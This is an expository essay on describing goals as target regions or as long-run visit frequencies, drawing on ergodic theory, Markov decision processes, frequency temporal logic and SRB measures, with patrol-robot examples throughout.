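# Goals as long-run averages or distributions over states

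## States, trajectories and long-run statistics

Researchers who study agents such as animals, robots or computer programs usually describe a goal as a state of the world, or a set of states, that the agent tries to bring about. A chess program tries to reach checkmate, and a delivery robot tries to reach an address. This description suits goals that an agent can finish, but it poorly suits ongoing ones, such as patrolling a site, keeping a steady body temperature or maintaining a factory's rate of output. Success at these can be judged only by how often the system is in each condition over a long period. The mathematics for such goals comes mostly from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run statistics of systems that change over time, and from the theory of Markov decision processes, which engineers, economists and AI researchers use to model sequences of choices.

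Suppose a robot works in a building with three rooms, A, B and C. If its owner wants it in room C, one photograph shows whether it has got there. If the owner wants it to patrol all three rooms, a photograph of it in room C doesn't show whether it is patrolling, because it could be passing through or it could have broken down there. No room or sequence of visits completes the patrol, since after A, B and C the robot has to go round again. Whether it meets the owner's goal depends on the whole log of its visits, in which each room has to keep appearing in about the right proportion.

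People who design patrol robots write their targets in this way. *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (Duan and Bullo, 2020) gives an example with twelve locations on a map of San Francisco, where each location's share of the visits should match its share of the recorded crimes. One location gets about 15 per cent of the visits and another about 4 per cent. None of the twelve target shares describes where the robot is at a given moment.

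### Attractors and the region view

The state space of a system is the set of all configurations it can be in. At the crudest level, the robot has three states. A pendulum's state is an angle and a speed, and the state of five particles in a box takes thirty numbers, three for position and three for velocity for each particle. A rule *f* sends each state to the next, and the sequence x₀, x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁), … is a trajectory. A trajectory continues forever, even if the system comes to rest, because the rule then sends the resting state to itself. "Reach room C" can therefore mean that the trajectory visits C at some time, or that it enters C and stays there. Either way, the goal is a region, meaning a set of states.

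An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach, and its basin is the set of starting points from which they do so. The simplest attractor is a fixed point. A pendulum with friction, for example, ends up hanging still wherever it starts. A limit cycle is a closed loop that neighbouring trajectories spiral onto. A pendulum clock has one because its mechanism replaces the energy lost to friction on each swing, and the clock returns to its usual swing after a nudge. A frictionless pendulum also swings for ever, but a nudge changes its swing permanently, so it has no limit cycle. On a chaotic attractor, the motion never settles into a loop. Exploratorium's *Chaotic Attractor* compares it to kneading dough: the system returns to the set after a disturbance, while states that lie close together on the set move apart exponentially fast. An observer can therefore be sure that the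 system will be on the attractor next month without knowing where on it.

Mathematicians have disagreed about how strictly to define an attractor. Ruelle (1981), in *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*, pointed out that the strange attractors seen in computer plots and physical experiments need not have an open basin, meaning one that contains a small neighbourhood of each of its points. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of ending up at the set, and that no smaller closed set do the same job. In one of Milnor's examples, the map x → x² − 1.401155…, almost every starting point in a suitable interval goes to a single fractal set, but every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that never go there. Under most older definitions, the map has no attractor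 on this interval. When a goal is described as an attractor, saying that a system reaches it from nearby therefore often means from most nearby starting points, not all.

The clearest statement of the region view builds on this theory. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it converges on 1.414 again, where most programs would crash or print a wrong answer. The program's basin does not include every number, although Flint writes that the first guess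 can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, a guess of 0 never changes, and with Flint's step size a guess of 100 diverges towards infinity. A review published with Flint's essay adds that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in its basin still tends to evolve towards the target.

The patrol fits this definition poorly. If the state is just the room the robot is in, a patrol covers every state, so the target set is as large as the basin and the robot has nothing to converge to. A richer state space that includes broken robots and robots out in the street gives a smaller target set, "working and indoors", but a robot that parks in room A forever is also in that set. Flint allows for limit cycles by counting every state in the loop as a target configuration, but the set then shows only which states the system passes through, not that it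 has to keep passing through them.

Some patrol goals can be expressed as regions of the state space if the state includes information about past visits. Duan and Bullo describe a measure called idleness, the time since any robot last visited a given place. If the state includes each room's idleness, then "no room's idleness is above ten minutes" is an ordinary region, which a good patrol enters and does not leave. This approach doesn't work for goals about the long-run proportion of visits each room receives. Adding a running tally of visits to the state would not help, because any tally at any moment is compatible with any long-run proportion.

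### Time averages, invariant measures and ergodicity

To state a proportion one needs a time average. Choose a quantity *g* that depends on the state, record it at every step of one trajectory, average the first T values, and let T grow without limit:

ḡ(x₀) = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · (g(x₀) + g(x₁) + … + g(x_{T−1}))

If g is 1 when the robot is in room A and 0 otherwise, ḡ is the long-run share of time the robot spends in A. The limit that defines ḡ can fail to exist, and theorems in ergodic theory give conditions under which it does exist.

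Two rooms are enough to show the rest. Let the robot follow a Markov chain, a process in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next one. From A it moves to B with probability 0.1 at each step, and from B it moves to A with probability 0.3. Suppose the robot is in A with probability 0.75 and in B with probability 0.25. One step later, the probability of A is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

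and nothing has changed. A distribution that the dynamics leave unchanged in this way is an invariant measure, or, in the usual language of Markov chains, a stationary distribution. Finding it is a matter of balancing traffic. If p is the probability of leaving A and q the probability of leaving B, the flow from A to B must equal the flow back, so d(A)·p = d(B)·q, which gives d(A) = q/(p + q) and d(B) = p/(p + q) as long as p and q are not both zero. With P for the table of transition probabilities, the general condition for a chain is dP = d. For a deterministic rule f and a measure μ, it is μ(f⁻¹(E)) = μ(E) for every set of states E: the weight on the states that are about to land in E equals the weight on E now.

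The robot is in exactly one room at a time, and the 75 per cent for room A is the share of its log entries that place it there. Duan and Bullo give the standard result that if a finite chain can get from every state to every other, the share of time it spends in each state converges, with probability 1, to that state's stationary share, wherever it started. The average gap between visits to a state is one divided by its share, so the robot returns to B every four steps on average. The effect of the starting point fades quickly. If the robot starts in A, the probability that it is in A falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.84 and 0.804 over the first three steps, and approaches 0.75.

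If the door between the rooms is locked, p and q are both zero and every distribution over the two rooms is invariant. This includes the equal split, even though each robot spends all its time in A or all of it in B. An invariant measure μ is ergodic if it cannot be split into separate invariant parts in this way, which means that every set E with f⁻¹(E) = E has μ(E) = 0 or μ(E) = 1. For a chain, E is a set of states that the process neither enters nor leaves. Room A is such a set, and the equal split gives it weight ½, so the equal split is not ergodic. Under an ergodic measure, almost every trajectory has the same time averages, and these equal the averages over the measure, so one long log is enough to estimate the proportions of time spent in each state.

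An invariant measure can carry information that an attractor lacks. Milnor discusses the map x → 2x² − 1, for which almost every trajectory that starts between −1 and 1 repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to every point of that interval. The attractor is the whole interval, so it gives an observer almost no information about where in the interval the system will be. But the system spends a definite share of its time in each part of the interval. If x is written as the cosine of an angle, the map doubles the angle, and for almost every start, repeated doubling spreads the angle evenly round the circle. Since x lies between −½ and ½ only when the angle is between 60 and 120 degrees or between 240 and 300, the system spends a third of its time in the middle half of the interval and two-thirds in the two outer quarters.

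Long-run shares also lose information, such as how long each visit lasts. A robot that switches between two rooms at every step spends half its time in each. So does a robot that switches with probability 0.01 per step, but its visits last a hundred steps on average. The timing of visits matters a lot for a guard robot. Duan and Bullo note that an intruder who has learned a fixed circuit can strike just after the robot leaves, and they score patrols on speed and unpredictability as well as visit frequency. A designer can fix the shares first and then choose among the many Markov chains that produce them. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes two popular ways to construct such a chain. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm builds a chain with any chosen shares, and the other method looks for the chain that settles into those shares fastest.

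### Adding choice

So far we have taken the robot's transition probabilities as given. In a Markov decision process (MDP), they depend on an agent's actions. An MDP has states s, actions a, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a), a number that scores the step. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability π(a | s) for each action. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain with its own trajectories and invariant measures. In the two-room building, the actions are "stay" and "go", and the policy "go with probability 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B" produces the chain above.

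The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · (expected number of the first T steps on which the agent is in s and does a)

For the two-room policy, this comes to 0.675 for staying in A, 0.175 for staying in B, and 0.075 for each of the two moves. The long-run average reward per step is then the sum of d(s, a)·r(s, a) over all pairs. If the owner pays 1 for every step that begins in room B, the patrol earns 0.25 per step, and a robot that goes to B and sits there earns 1. If the owner pays 1 for every change of room, the patrol earns 0.15, and a robot that shuttles back and forth without a pause earns 1. The same formula thus scores a goal of arriving and a goal of keeping something up. (Much work on MDPs gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The long-run average weights all steps alike.)

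### Region or regime

A regime is a stable long-run pattern of visits to states, described by the frequency of each state rather than by a final state. A robot that enters room C and stays there has a regime with a long-run frequency of 1 for C, so "enter and do not leave" is a limiting case. Long-run frequencies can't capture some ordinary goals, such as "enter C at least once", because a robot that enters C once and never returns has the same long-run frequency for C, zero, as one that never enters.

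Theorists of goal-directedness have used attractors to describe goals, which leaves open whether a goal is a state, a trajectory or a long-run statistic. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor", roughly, an attractor of a system kept running by a flow of energy. Such an attractor might be a point, a loop or something chaotic. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, apply the idea to Lenia, a simulated grid in which one local rule updates every cell and some patterns glide along while holding their shape. They placed four of these patterns in ten environments with blanked-out regions, starting each in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blank regions, and large turns occurred only when the pattern recovered slowly and was badly distorted along the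 way. Cool and colleagues suggest that the goal, if there is one, is to persist as a recognizable pattern, with position and heading free to vary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly describes the most primitive goal of living things as becoming and remaining viable, whereas a machine's goal usually comes from an outside observer.

Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about which goal a system has. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one can explain any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing some goal, even a rock, whose goal would be to roll downhill. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Even if a region the agent enters and a regime it keeps are only two models of its target, the choice between them changes what an observer should expect. Suppose an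 observer finds the two-room robot in room B after an hour. If its goal is to be in B, it should stay, and leaving would be a fault. If its goal is to spend three times as long in A as in B, it should leave within three or four steps on average, and staying would be a fault. The choice also changes how much a lapse matters, since a year in the wrong room is a year of failure to be in the region but has no effect on a long-run average.

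## Choosing what kind of target to write down

A robot's owner can choose targets besides "be in room B" and "spend a quarter of the time in room B". The table lists six forms a target can take, roughly from the weakest to the most detailed. C is a set of states, such as a room. d(s) is the share of time the system spends in state s, and m(s, s′) is the share of its steps that go from s to s′. The owner chooses the numbers p, q and r.

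| Target | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach C once | F C | Deliver a parcel to room C |
| Stay in C always | G C | Never leave the building |
| Return to C infinitely often | GF C | Keep coming back to the charging dock |
| Spend at least a share p of the time in C | lim inf (T → ∞) (1/T) · (number of the first T steps spent in C) ≥ p | Be at the front desk 30 per cent of the time |
| Match a distribution | d(s) = q(s) for every s | Divide visits among places in proportion to their crime |
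| Match the order of visits | m(s, s′) = r(s, s′) for every pair | Go round the rooms clockwise |

The letters F and G come from linear temporal logic (LTL), a language engineers use to state how a system must behave over time. F C is true at a step if the system is in C then or at some later step, and G C is true if it is in C then and at every later step. GF C therefore means that the system is in C at infinitely many steps, while FG C means that it is always in C from some step onwards. The share condition, written Gᵖ C, comes from Forejt and Krčál's *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015). They use a lower limit (lim inf), the lowest level that the running share keeps coming back to, because the running share may never settle.

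These targets can't all be ranked in a single order of strictness. A system that matches m also matches d, since summing m(s, s′) over all s′ gives d(s), and d determines the share of time spent in every set. A positive share of time in C implies infinitely many visits to C, and therefore at least one. But G C is stricter than a share of 1 in C, and no statement about long-run shares implies it.

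A share of time also differs from a probability. If the door between A and B is locked, a robot placed in one of them at random has an even chance of being in A, but it will spend either all its time there or none. Antonelli, Buda and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* that the numbers in PCTL, a probabilistic temporal logic, are probabilities over alternative runs, not frequencies within one run.

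### Why temporal logic cannot state a share

Forejt and Krčál give the example of a network service that answers queries and sometimes shuts down for maintenance. An LTL formula can require both activities to keep happening forever, but it can't limit how often maintenance happens. A service that shuts down at every second opportunity meets the requirement, and so does one that shuts down at opportunities 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

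No LTL formula can express the goal that a robot spend at least half its time in room A, because checking that goal takes more than a fixed amount of memory. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Rabin automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the log step by step and accepts or rejects it according to which internal states keep recurring. If such a machine accepted exactly the logs that meet the goal, it would have to accept a log that alternates N steps in A with N steps in B, where N is larger than the machine's number of internal states. During each stretch in B, the machine would then pass through some internal state twice. Repeating the steps between those two moments in every stretch in B leaves the same internal states recurring, so the machine would accept the new log too, even though the robot now spends less than half its time in A.

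The same limit applies to every requirement that a finite automaton of this kind can check, a class known as the ω-regular properties. *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) proves that the condition "the long-run average exceeds this threshold" can fall outside the class. *On Omega-Languages Defined by Mean-Payoff Conditions* (Alur, Degorre and colleagues) gives the example of requiring that a network lose only a negligible number of messages.

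LTL can still enforce a minimum share of time indirectly, by limiting the gaps between visits. If at every step the robot is in A or will be there within the next three steps, then it spends at least a quarter of its time in A. This rule is much stricter than requiring the share itself, because a robot that works in A for one month in every four has the right share but breaks the rule by staying away for three months at a time.

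An obvious remedy is to add percentages to the logic, but this can make it undecidable. In *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020) added one operator, "at least half of the past steps met this condition", to a fragment of LTL whose only temporal operator is F. They proved that no algorithm can tell, for every formula in the resulting logic, whether any log satisfies it. The new operator lets a formula test whether two counts are equal, which is enough to imitate a general-purpose computer. Forejt and Krčál's operator Gᵖ avoids this difficulty on Markov chains, where calculating the probability that a formula with Gᵖ holds is no harder, in the standard classification of difficulty, than for ordinary LTL. So an owner can state shares without adding much computational difficulty, but has to choose the frequency operator carefully.

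A deadline removes much of the difficulty. Antonelli and colleagues imagine an image generator that must produce six pictures of engineers, three of men and three of women. If the first three show men, balance is still possible, but a fourth man rules it out. A generator that draws a man 75 per cent of the time has only a one in 64 chance of recovering from three men. Because the series has a fixed end, a tally and a step counter are enough to judge it. Adding them to the state makes "six pictures made, three of them of men" an ordinary region of the enlarged state space. An owner who cares about one night's patrol can write the share this way. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) gives formulas for the share over a whole run and over a window such as the first twenty time units.

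### Achievement and maintenance goals

People who program software agents make part of this choice under other names. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes two main types of goal. An agent adopts an achievement goal to bring about some state, such as a finished experiment, and drops it once the state holds. A maintenance goal is a condition the agent keeps true indefinitely. The paper's Mars rover, for example, should always have enough charge to get back to base. In the table's terms, an achievement goal is F C and a maintenance goal aims at G C.

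Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes transient goals, such as driving to a destination, from invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, and argues that an agent needs both because achieving one doesn't ensure the other. Another of Sifakis's invariants is keeping performance above a threshold. If performance means output per hour, it is already an average, and the condition has no definite meaning until someone chooses the time window to average over.

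Maintenance goals can be reactive or proactive. Under a reactive goal, the agent acts after the condition fails; for example, the rover refuels once its fuel has dropped below the threshold. Under a proactive goal, the agent avoids situations that would lead to a failure, for instance by turning back early. Research on proactive maintenance goals goes back at least to *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006). But *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) reported that almost all the main platforms for agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions handled only reactive ones.

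The reactive target "whenever C fails, restore it eventually" is weaker than it sounds. Its formula, G(not C → F C), is logically equivalent to GF C. A rover that spends 99 per cent of its time below the fuel threshold satisfies it, as long as it always refuels eventually. An owner who wants more has to add a time limit on repairs or a minimum share of time during which C holds.

Reactive maintenance goals have a computational advantage over achievement goals. In Yadav and Sardina's logic, the time needed to check what agents can bring about may grow exponentially with the number of achievement goals, but grows only polynomially with the size of the problem for reactive maintenance goals. This is probably because checking achievement goals requires tracking which ones each agent has already dropped, while the current state is enough to determine which maintenance conditions need repair.

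Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, adds preferences to optimize, such as keeping a route short. A preference ranks courses of action but never counts as satisfied. A high rate of output is a preference of this kind, usually stated as a long-run average of reward. Keeping the temperature within a thermostat's acceptable range, by contrast, is one of Molina's maintenance goals.

### How far a region goal will go

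*Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) builds the region view into its definition of a goal as a set of interchangeable world states that an agent, in a given situation, wants to bring about by its own action. The paper excludes general improvement because it specifies no particular value to reach and so has no definite end. This is a good reason to distinguish "produce as much as possible" from "produce a hundred", but a weaker reason to exclude a patrol, since "a third of the time in each room" does specify a value. The paper also requires that an agent be able to compare the effects of its actions with the goal in the same terms. A patrol robot can do this by comparing the share of time it has spent in each room so far with the target, but no world state at any one moment amounts to success.

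Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, goes further and requires that a system stay in its goal forever once it enters, summing this up as "a goal-state is an attractor". This requirement is part of a deliberately simple model in which each individual jumps at random until it hits its goal. Butterfield concedes that such behaviour hardly deserves the name "control", and doesn't argue that every goal must work this way.

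The region view still covers many cases, because a system that enters C and stays there has a long-run share of 1 in C. (If it enters at step k, its share by step T is 1 − k/T.) But a system can have a long-run share of 1 in C without ever staying there for good. Suppose a guard is at its post except at square-numbered steps (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). By step T it has been away at most √T times, so its share of absences is at most 1/√T, which is 10 per cent after a hundred steps, 1 per cent after ten thousand and 0.1 per cent after a million. Its long-run share of time at the post is exactly 1, but it never stops leaving, so FG C is false. *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* (2024) lists the squares, the cubes and the primes among the infinite sets whose share of the whole numbers tends to zero. The primes thin out far more slowly than the squares, and a guard away at every prime-numbered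 step would still miss nearly 8 per cent of the first million steps.

The absences can even grow longer. Singha and Hom (2021), in *Influence of different kind of thin sets in the theory of convergence*, discuss a sequence with an exceptional stretch of k steps beginning at step 2ᵏ, for every k. A guard with this schedule is away for 20 steps in a row shortly after step one million, and later for a thousand and for a million. The stretches are so far apart that their share of all steps still tends to zero. Mathematicians say such a sequence converges statistically, because the steps at which it is far from its limit have a long-run share of zero. Singha and Hom propose a stricter notion of convergence that separates cases statistical convergence treats alike.

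Whether the gap matters in practice depends on the agent. Forejt and Krčál ask for a strategy under which the network service goes for maintenance infinitely often, yet the long-run share of time it handles queries properly is 1. Doing maintenance at opportunities 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on achieves this, but they show that no strategy with finite memory can. With finite memory, the service becomes a finite Markov chain, in which anything that happens infinitely often has a positive long-run frequency. So for a robot with finitely many states and a fixed policy, a share of 1 means that, with probability 1, the robot eventually stays in the target states for good. The gap appears when there are infinitely many states or when behaviour keeps changing, as in a learning program that experiments at longer and longer intervals.

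Forejt and Krčál regard a share of 1 as a useful, weaker alternative to "always" for systems where rare failures are acceptable. They warn that a strategy can meet this target and still behave in an "insensible" way, as long as it does so with zero frequency. An owner for whom a single absence would be a disaster needs the target G C.

### Three patrols with equal shares

Long-run shares leave out the order of visits as well as their length. For example, three robots might move between rooms A, B and C, changing rooms at every step. One goes clockwise (A, B, C, A), one anticlockwise (A, C, B, A), and one picks either of the other two rooms with probability ½ each time. All three spend a third of their time in each room and return to a given room every three steps on average.

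| Robot | Time in each room | Each clockwise move (A→B, B→C, C→A) | Each anticlockwise move (A→C, C→B, B→A) | Randomness per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 1/3 | 1/3 of steps | 0 | 0 bits |
| Anticlockwise | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 of steps | 0 bits |
| Random walker | 1/3 | 1/6 of steps | 1/6 of steps | 1 bit |

The transition shares in the middle columns tell all three apart. The last column gives the average information in the next move for an observer who knows the robot's policy and its current room. For a Markov chain with transition probabilities P(s, s′), it is

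h = −Σₛ d(s) Σₛ′ P(s, s′) log₂ P(s, s′)

The walker tosses one fair coin in each room, so h = 1. This number distinguishes the walker from the two circuits, but not the circuits from each other.

The walker is harder for an intruder to predict, but it sometimes leaves a room empty for a long time, while the circuits never leave one empty for more than two steps. Once the walker has left A, it returns with probability ½ at each later step, so about one in 512 gaps between visits is longer than ten steps.

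Transition shares also fail to distinguish some robots that behave differently. Suppose a fourth robot tosses a coin each time it reaches A, then does a full lap in the direction given by the toss. Each of the six moves makes up a sixth of its steps, as for the walker. But it tosses only one coin per lap, so its randomness is ⅓ of a bit per step. It also never goes A, B, A, which the walker does about once in twelve steps. To tell these two robots apart, the owner has to specify the frequencies of three-room sequences. Longer sequences can distinguish still more pairs of robots.

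### A rule for choosing

A target can always be made more detailed, so it makes sense to start with the weakest one and strengthen it only when it fails. A target fails if the owner would reject some behaviour that meets it, and it then needs another condition. If a serious search finds no such behaviour, the target is strong enough.

For the patrol, "visit each room once" is too weak, because the robot could do one lap and then stop. "Return to each room infinitely often" is also too weak, because the time between visits could grow without limit. "Spend at least a quarter of the time in each room" is enough for an owner who cares only about total coverage, for example to take air samples. If no room may stand empty for long, the target can limit each absence to three steps, which implies the quarter share without mentioning frequencies. An owner who also worries that an intruder might watch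 and learn the route can require a minimum amount of randomness. The robot that tosses a coin at A meets both conditions, since its route is random but never leaves a room empty for more than three steps.

Any detail beyond this rules out behaviour the owner would have accepted. If the door between A and B jams, a robot told to go round clockwise can no longer do so, but one told to leave no room empty for more than three steps can still comply by repeating the route A, C, B, C.

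## Checking that the long-run average exists

A target such as "spend a quarter of the time in each room" makes sense only if the share of time in each room settles to some value. In a finite Markov chain that can get from every state to every other, the share settles to the same value wherever the chain starts. This isn't guaranteed in many other systems, such as those that are chaotic or whose state can take infinitely many values, like a temperature or a position. Their running average may converge to different values from different starts, or never converge. If it never converges, the system has no long-run average to compare with a target such as "an average output of 100 an hour". If the value depends on the start, the target is incomplete until the owner says which starts it covers.

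### From invariant measures to time averages

If a system with a continuous rule has a long-run distribution, that distribution is an invariant measure, so the owner can first check whether the system has an invariant measure. Krylov and Bogolyubov proved in 1937 that every continuous rule on a compact state space has one. A rule is continuous if it sends nearby states to nearby states. When each state is a finite list of numbers, the space is compact if the numbers stay within fixed bounds and the space includes its boundary.

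To find an invariant distribution, the proof takes any starting distribution, follows it for n steps, and averages the n distributions. Applying the rule once more to this average drops the first distribution from the list and adds a new one at the end, which changes the weight of any set by at most 1/n. For large n, the average is therefore nearly invariant. Compactness ensures that the averages converge along some sequence of increasing n, and continuity ensures that the limit is exactly invariant. *The Geometric Approach for Constructing Sinai-Ruelle-Bowen Measures* (Climenhaga, Luzzatto and Pesin, 2016) describes how mathematicians still construct useful invariant measures this way, starting from ordinary volume.

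The theorem needs both conditions. The rule x → x + 1 on the real line is continuous but has no invariant probability measure, because every distribution drifts off to infinity. On the interval from 0 to 1, let the rule halve every number except 0, which it sends to 1. The interval is compact, but the rule is discontinuous at 0, and again there is no invariant probability measure. Trajectories approach 0 without reaching it, and one that starts at 0 jumps to 1. Continuity is worth checking for built systems, because thermostats and computer programs contain if-then switches that make their rules discontinuous.

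An invariant measure may also be of no use to the owner. In the locked-door example there was more than one, and for a robot that will eventually break down for good, the only one puts all its weight on "broken".

Birkhoff's ergodic theorem implies that, under an ergodic measure μ, time averages converge to averages over μ for μ-almost every start. If μ is invariant but not ergodic, time averages still converge for μ-almost every start, but different starts may give different limits. "μ-almost every" means that the exceptions have weight zero under μ, but they may be common in other senses, which becomes a problem below.

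### A chaotic map with definite statistics

The theorem is especially useful for the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1. This is the earlier map x → 2x² − 1 in a different scale. If x = sin²θ, each step doubles θ, so small errors grow quickly, and two trajectories that start a millionth apart are usually unrelated after about twenty steps. As before, the attractor is the whole interval, so a region goal based on it could only be "stay between 0 and 1".

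The map's long-run shares come from an invariant measure with density

ρ(x) = 1 / (π√(x(1 − x)))

To check this, take any value y strictly between 0 and 1. Two points map to it, x = (1 ± √(1 − y))/2. At both of them x(1 − x) = y/4, so the density there is 2/(π√y). Near both points the map stretches lengths by a factor of |4 − 8x| = 4√(1 − y), which thins the density by the same factor. After one step, the density at y is therefore

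2 × [2/(π√y)] / [4√(1 − y)] = 1/(π√(y(1 − y)))

which is the density it had before.

The weight between 0 and a is (2/π)·arcsin √a. The system spends about 20.5 per cent of its time in [0, 0.1] but only about 6.4 per cent in [0.45, 0.55], which is equally wide. The measure μ is ergodic, so by Birkhoff's theorem the weights equal the long-run shares of time for μ-almost every starting point. Because the density is positive everywhere inside [0, 1], any set with zero weight under μ also has zero length. A starting point picked at random from [0, 1] therefore has these shares with probability 1, and its long-run average of x is 0.5.

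Here too, the mean gap between visits to a set is one divided by the share of time spent in it. Kac proved this in 1947 for any ergodic invariant measure and any set of positive weight. In a log of T steps with N visits, the gaps add up to roughly T, so the mean gap is about T/N. Since N/T tends to the weight of the set, the mean gap tends to one divided by that weight. For [0, 0.1], the mean return time is 1/0.205, or about 4.9 steps.

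Few gaps are close to this mean. From any point below about 0.026, the next step also lands in [0, 0.1]. Half of the time spent in [0, 0.1] is spent at such points, so half of the gaps last one step. The other half average about 8.8 steps.

Some starts have a long-run average other than 0.5. From x = 0.75 the map gives 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the system never moves and its average is 0.75. The start 0.25 leads to 0.75 in one step and has the same average. A start at 0 has an average of 0, and a trajectory that alternates between about 0.35 and 0.90 has an average of 0.625. There are infinitely many such cycles, and every part of the interval contains starts that lead to them. The total length of these starts is zero, however, so an owner who says "the average is 0.5" is right about random starts, though not about a machine set to exactly 0.75. The cycles are also unstable. Near 0.75, for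 example, an error doubles at each step, so a system that starts one ten-millionth away has visibly left after about twenty steps.

### Starts that lie off the attractor

In the logistic map, the sets with zero weight are also the sets with zero length, so both meanings of "almost every" agree. They can differ in a system that loses energy to friction, because such systems typically shrink volumes. If each step halves the volume of a set of starting points, less than a millionth of that volume remains after twenty steps, and the attractor that the points approach has zero volume. Every invariant measure on the attractor therefore puts all its weight on a set that a random starting point misses with probability 1.

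Birkhoff's theorem then guarantees very little about random starts. For a pendulum with friction, the invariant measure that matters puts all its weight on hanging still, so the theorem only covers a pendulum that is already hanging still. Young makes the same point about chaotic attractors in *What are SRB measures, and which dynamical systems have them?* The useful measure there sits on a set of zero volume but gives the long-run averages of trajectories that start all around that set, which Birkhoff's theorem doesn't guarantee.

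An invariant measure μ is a physical measure if, for a set of starting states with positive volume, the time average of every continuous quantity converges to its average over μ. Climenhaga and colleagues' simplest example is an attracting fixed point, whose physical measure is a point mass, meaning that all its weight is on that one state. The invariant measure of the logistic map is physical too, because it is ergodic and has a density.

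The word "continuous" matters when a target is written as a share of time. A pendulum with ordinary friction approaches rest but never reaches it. Its physical measure gives exact rest a weight of 1, but the pendulum spends no time there. The quantity "1 if exactly at rest, otherwise 0" jumps at the one state with all the weight, so the definition doesn't cover it. A target with a margin, such as "within one degree of vertical and moving slower than one degree per second", avoids the problem. More generally, if the boundary of a region C has weight zero under μ, the share of time spent in C converges to μ(C) for the starts that μ governs.

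### Four descriptions of an SRB measure

Defining physical measures doesn't show that a given system has one. In the 1970s, Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen proved that Axiom A attractors, a large class of chaotic attractors, have physical measures. At each point of such an attractor, the possible directions of movement split into two groups. The rule stretches distances along one group and shrinks them along the other, each by at least a fixed factor. Repeated stretching and folding produces infinitely many layers with zero total volume. Each irreducible attractor of this kind carries exactly one Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measure, and Young gives four equivalent ways to distinguish it from the other invariant measures.

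One is smoothness along the layers. The measure has a density in the stretching directions, as the logistic map's measure does, but usually has none across the layers. In this sense it is the invariant measure closest to ordinary volume.

Another compares entropy with stretching. The entropy of a measure is the rate at which the system produces information that an observer could not have predicted from its past. It never exceeds the average logarithmic rate of stretching, and only the SRB measure makes the two equal. The logistic map illustrates the comparison, although Young's theorem does not cover it because the map is not invertible. Under its invariant density, the map stretches by an average of one bit per step and produces one bit of information per step, because each doubling of the angle reveals another binary digit of the starting point. The point mass at 0.75 also has one bit of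 stretching per step, but its entropy is zero because an observer learns nothing from watching a system that stays at 0.75.

The third description is that the time average of every continuous quantity converges to its average over the SRB measure for all starting points near the attractor, except a set of zero volume. This is a stronger condition than being a physical measure, which requires this convergence only for a set of starting points with positive volume.

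The fourth adds a small random disturbance to every step. The disturbed system has a stationary distribution, which converges to the SRB measure as the disturbances shrink to zero. Kolmogorov had suggested that such limits are what people can observe, since the world is always a little noisy. Kifer proved that this property is equivalent to smoothness along the layers. An exceptional start like 0.75 rarely matters in practice because noise moves the system away from it.

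An owner would care most about the last two, because together they mean that the long-run average is the same from almost every nearby starting state and barely changes under small disturbances. The first two mainly help prove that the measure exists.

Outside Axiom A, the four descriptions are no longer all equivalent. Smoothness along the stretching directions and the entropy formula remain equivalent under very general conditions, and mathematicians now define an SRB measure by this smoothness. An ergodic SRB measure is physical if every direction stretches or shrinks exponentially on average. But many physical measures are not SRB measures, and when Young wrote, no general theorem connected SRB measures with noise.

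### What a physical measure leaves out

Young remarks that physical measures do not distinguish chaotic attractors from simple equilibria. This makes them a convenient single format for targets. "Hang still" can be written as a physical measure concentrated on one state, and "patrol the building" as one spread over many. For the same reason, we learn almost nothing about what a system does from knowing that it has a physical measure, since even a stone that rolls into a hollow and stops there has one. The content of a target is the particular measure it specifies and the size of the set of starting states that lead to it.

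Even naming the measure can leave out something important, as in Young's example of the figure-eight attractor. At its centre is a saddle, a point of rest that attracts along one direction and repels along another, like a mountain pass. The paths that leave the saddle loop back to it, tracing a figure of eight. Nearby trajectories follow the figure more and more closely and slow down each time they pass the saddle. These slow passages grow longer without limit, while the trips between them take about the same time, so the share of time spent near the saddle tends to 1.

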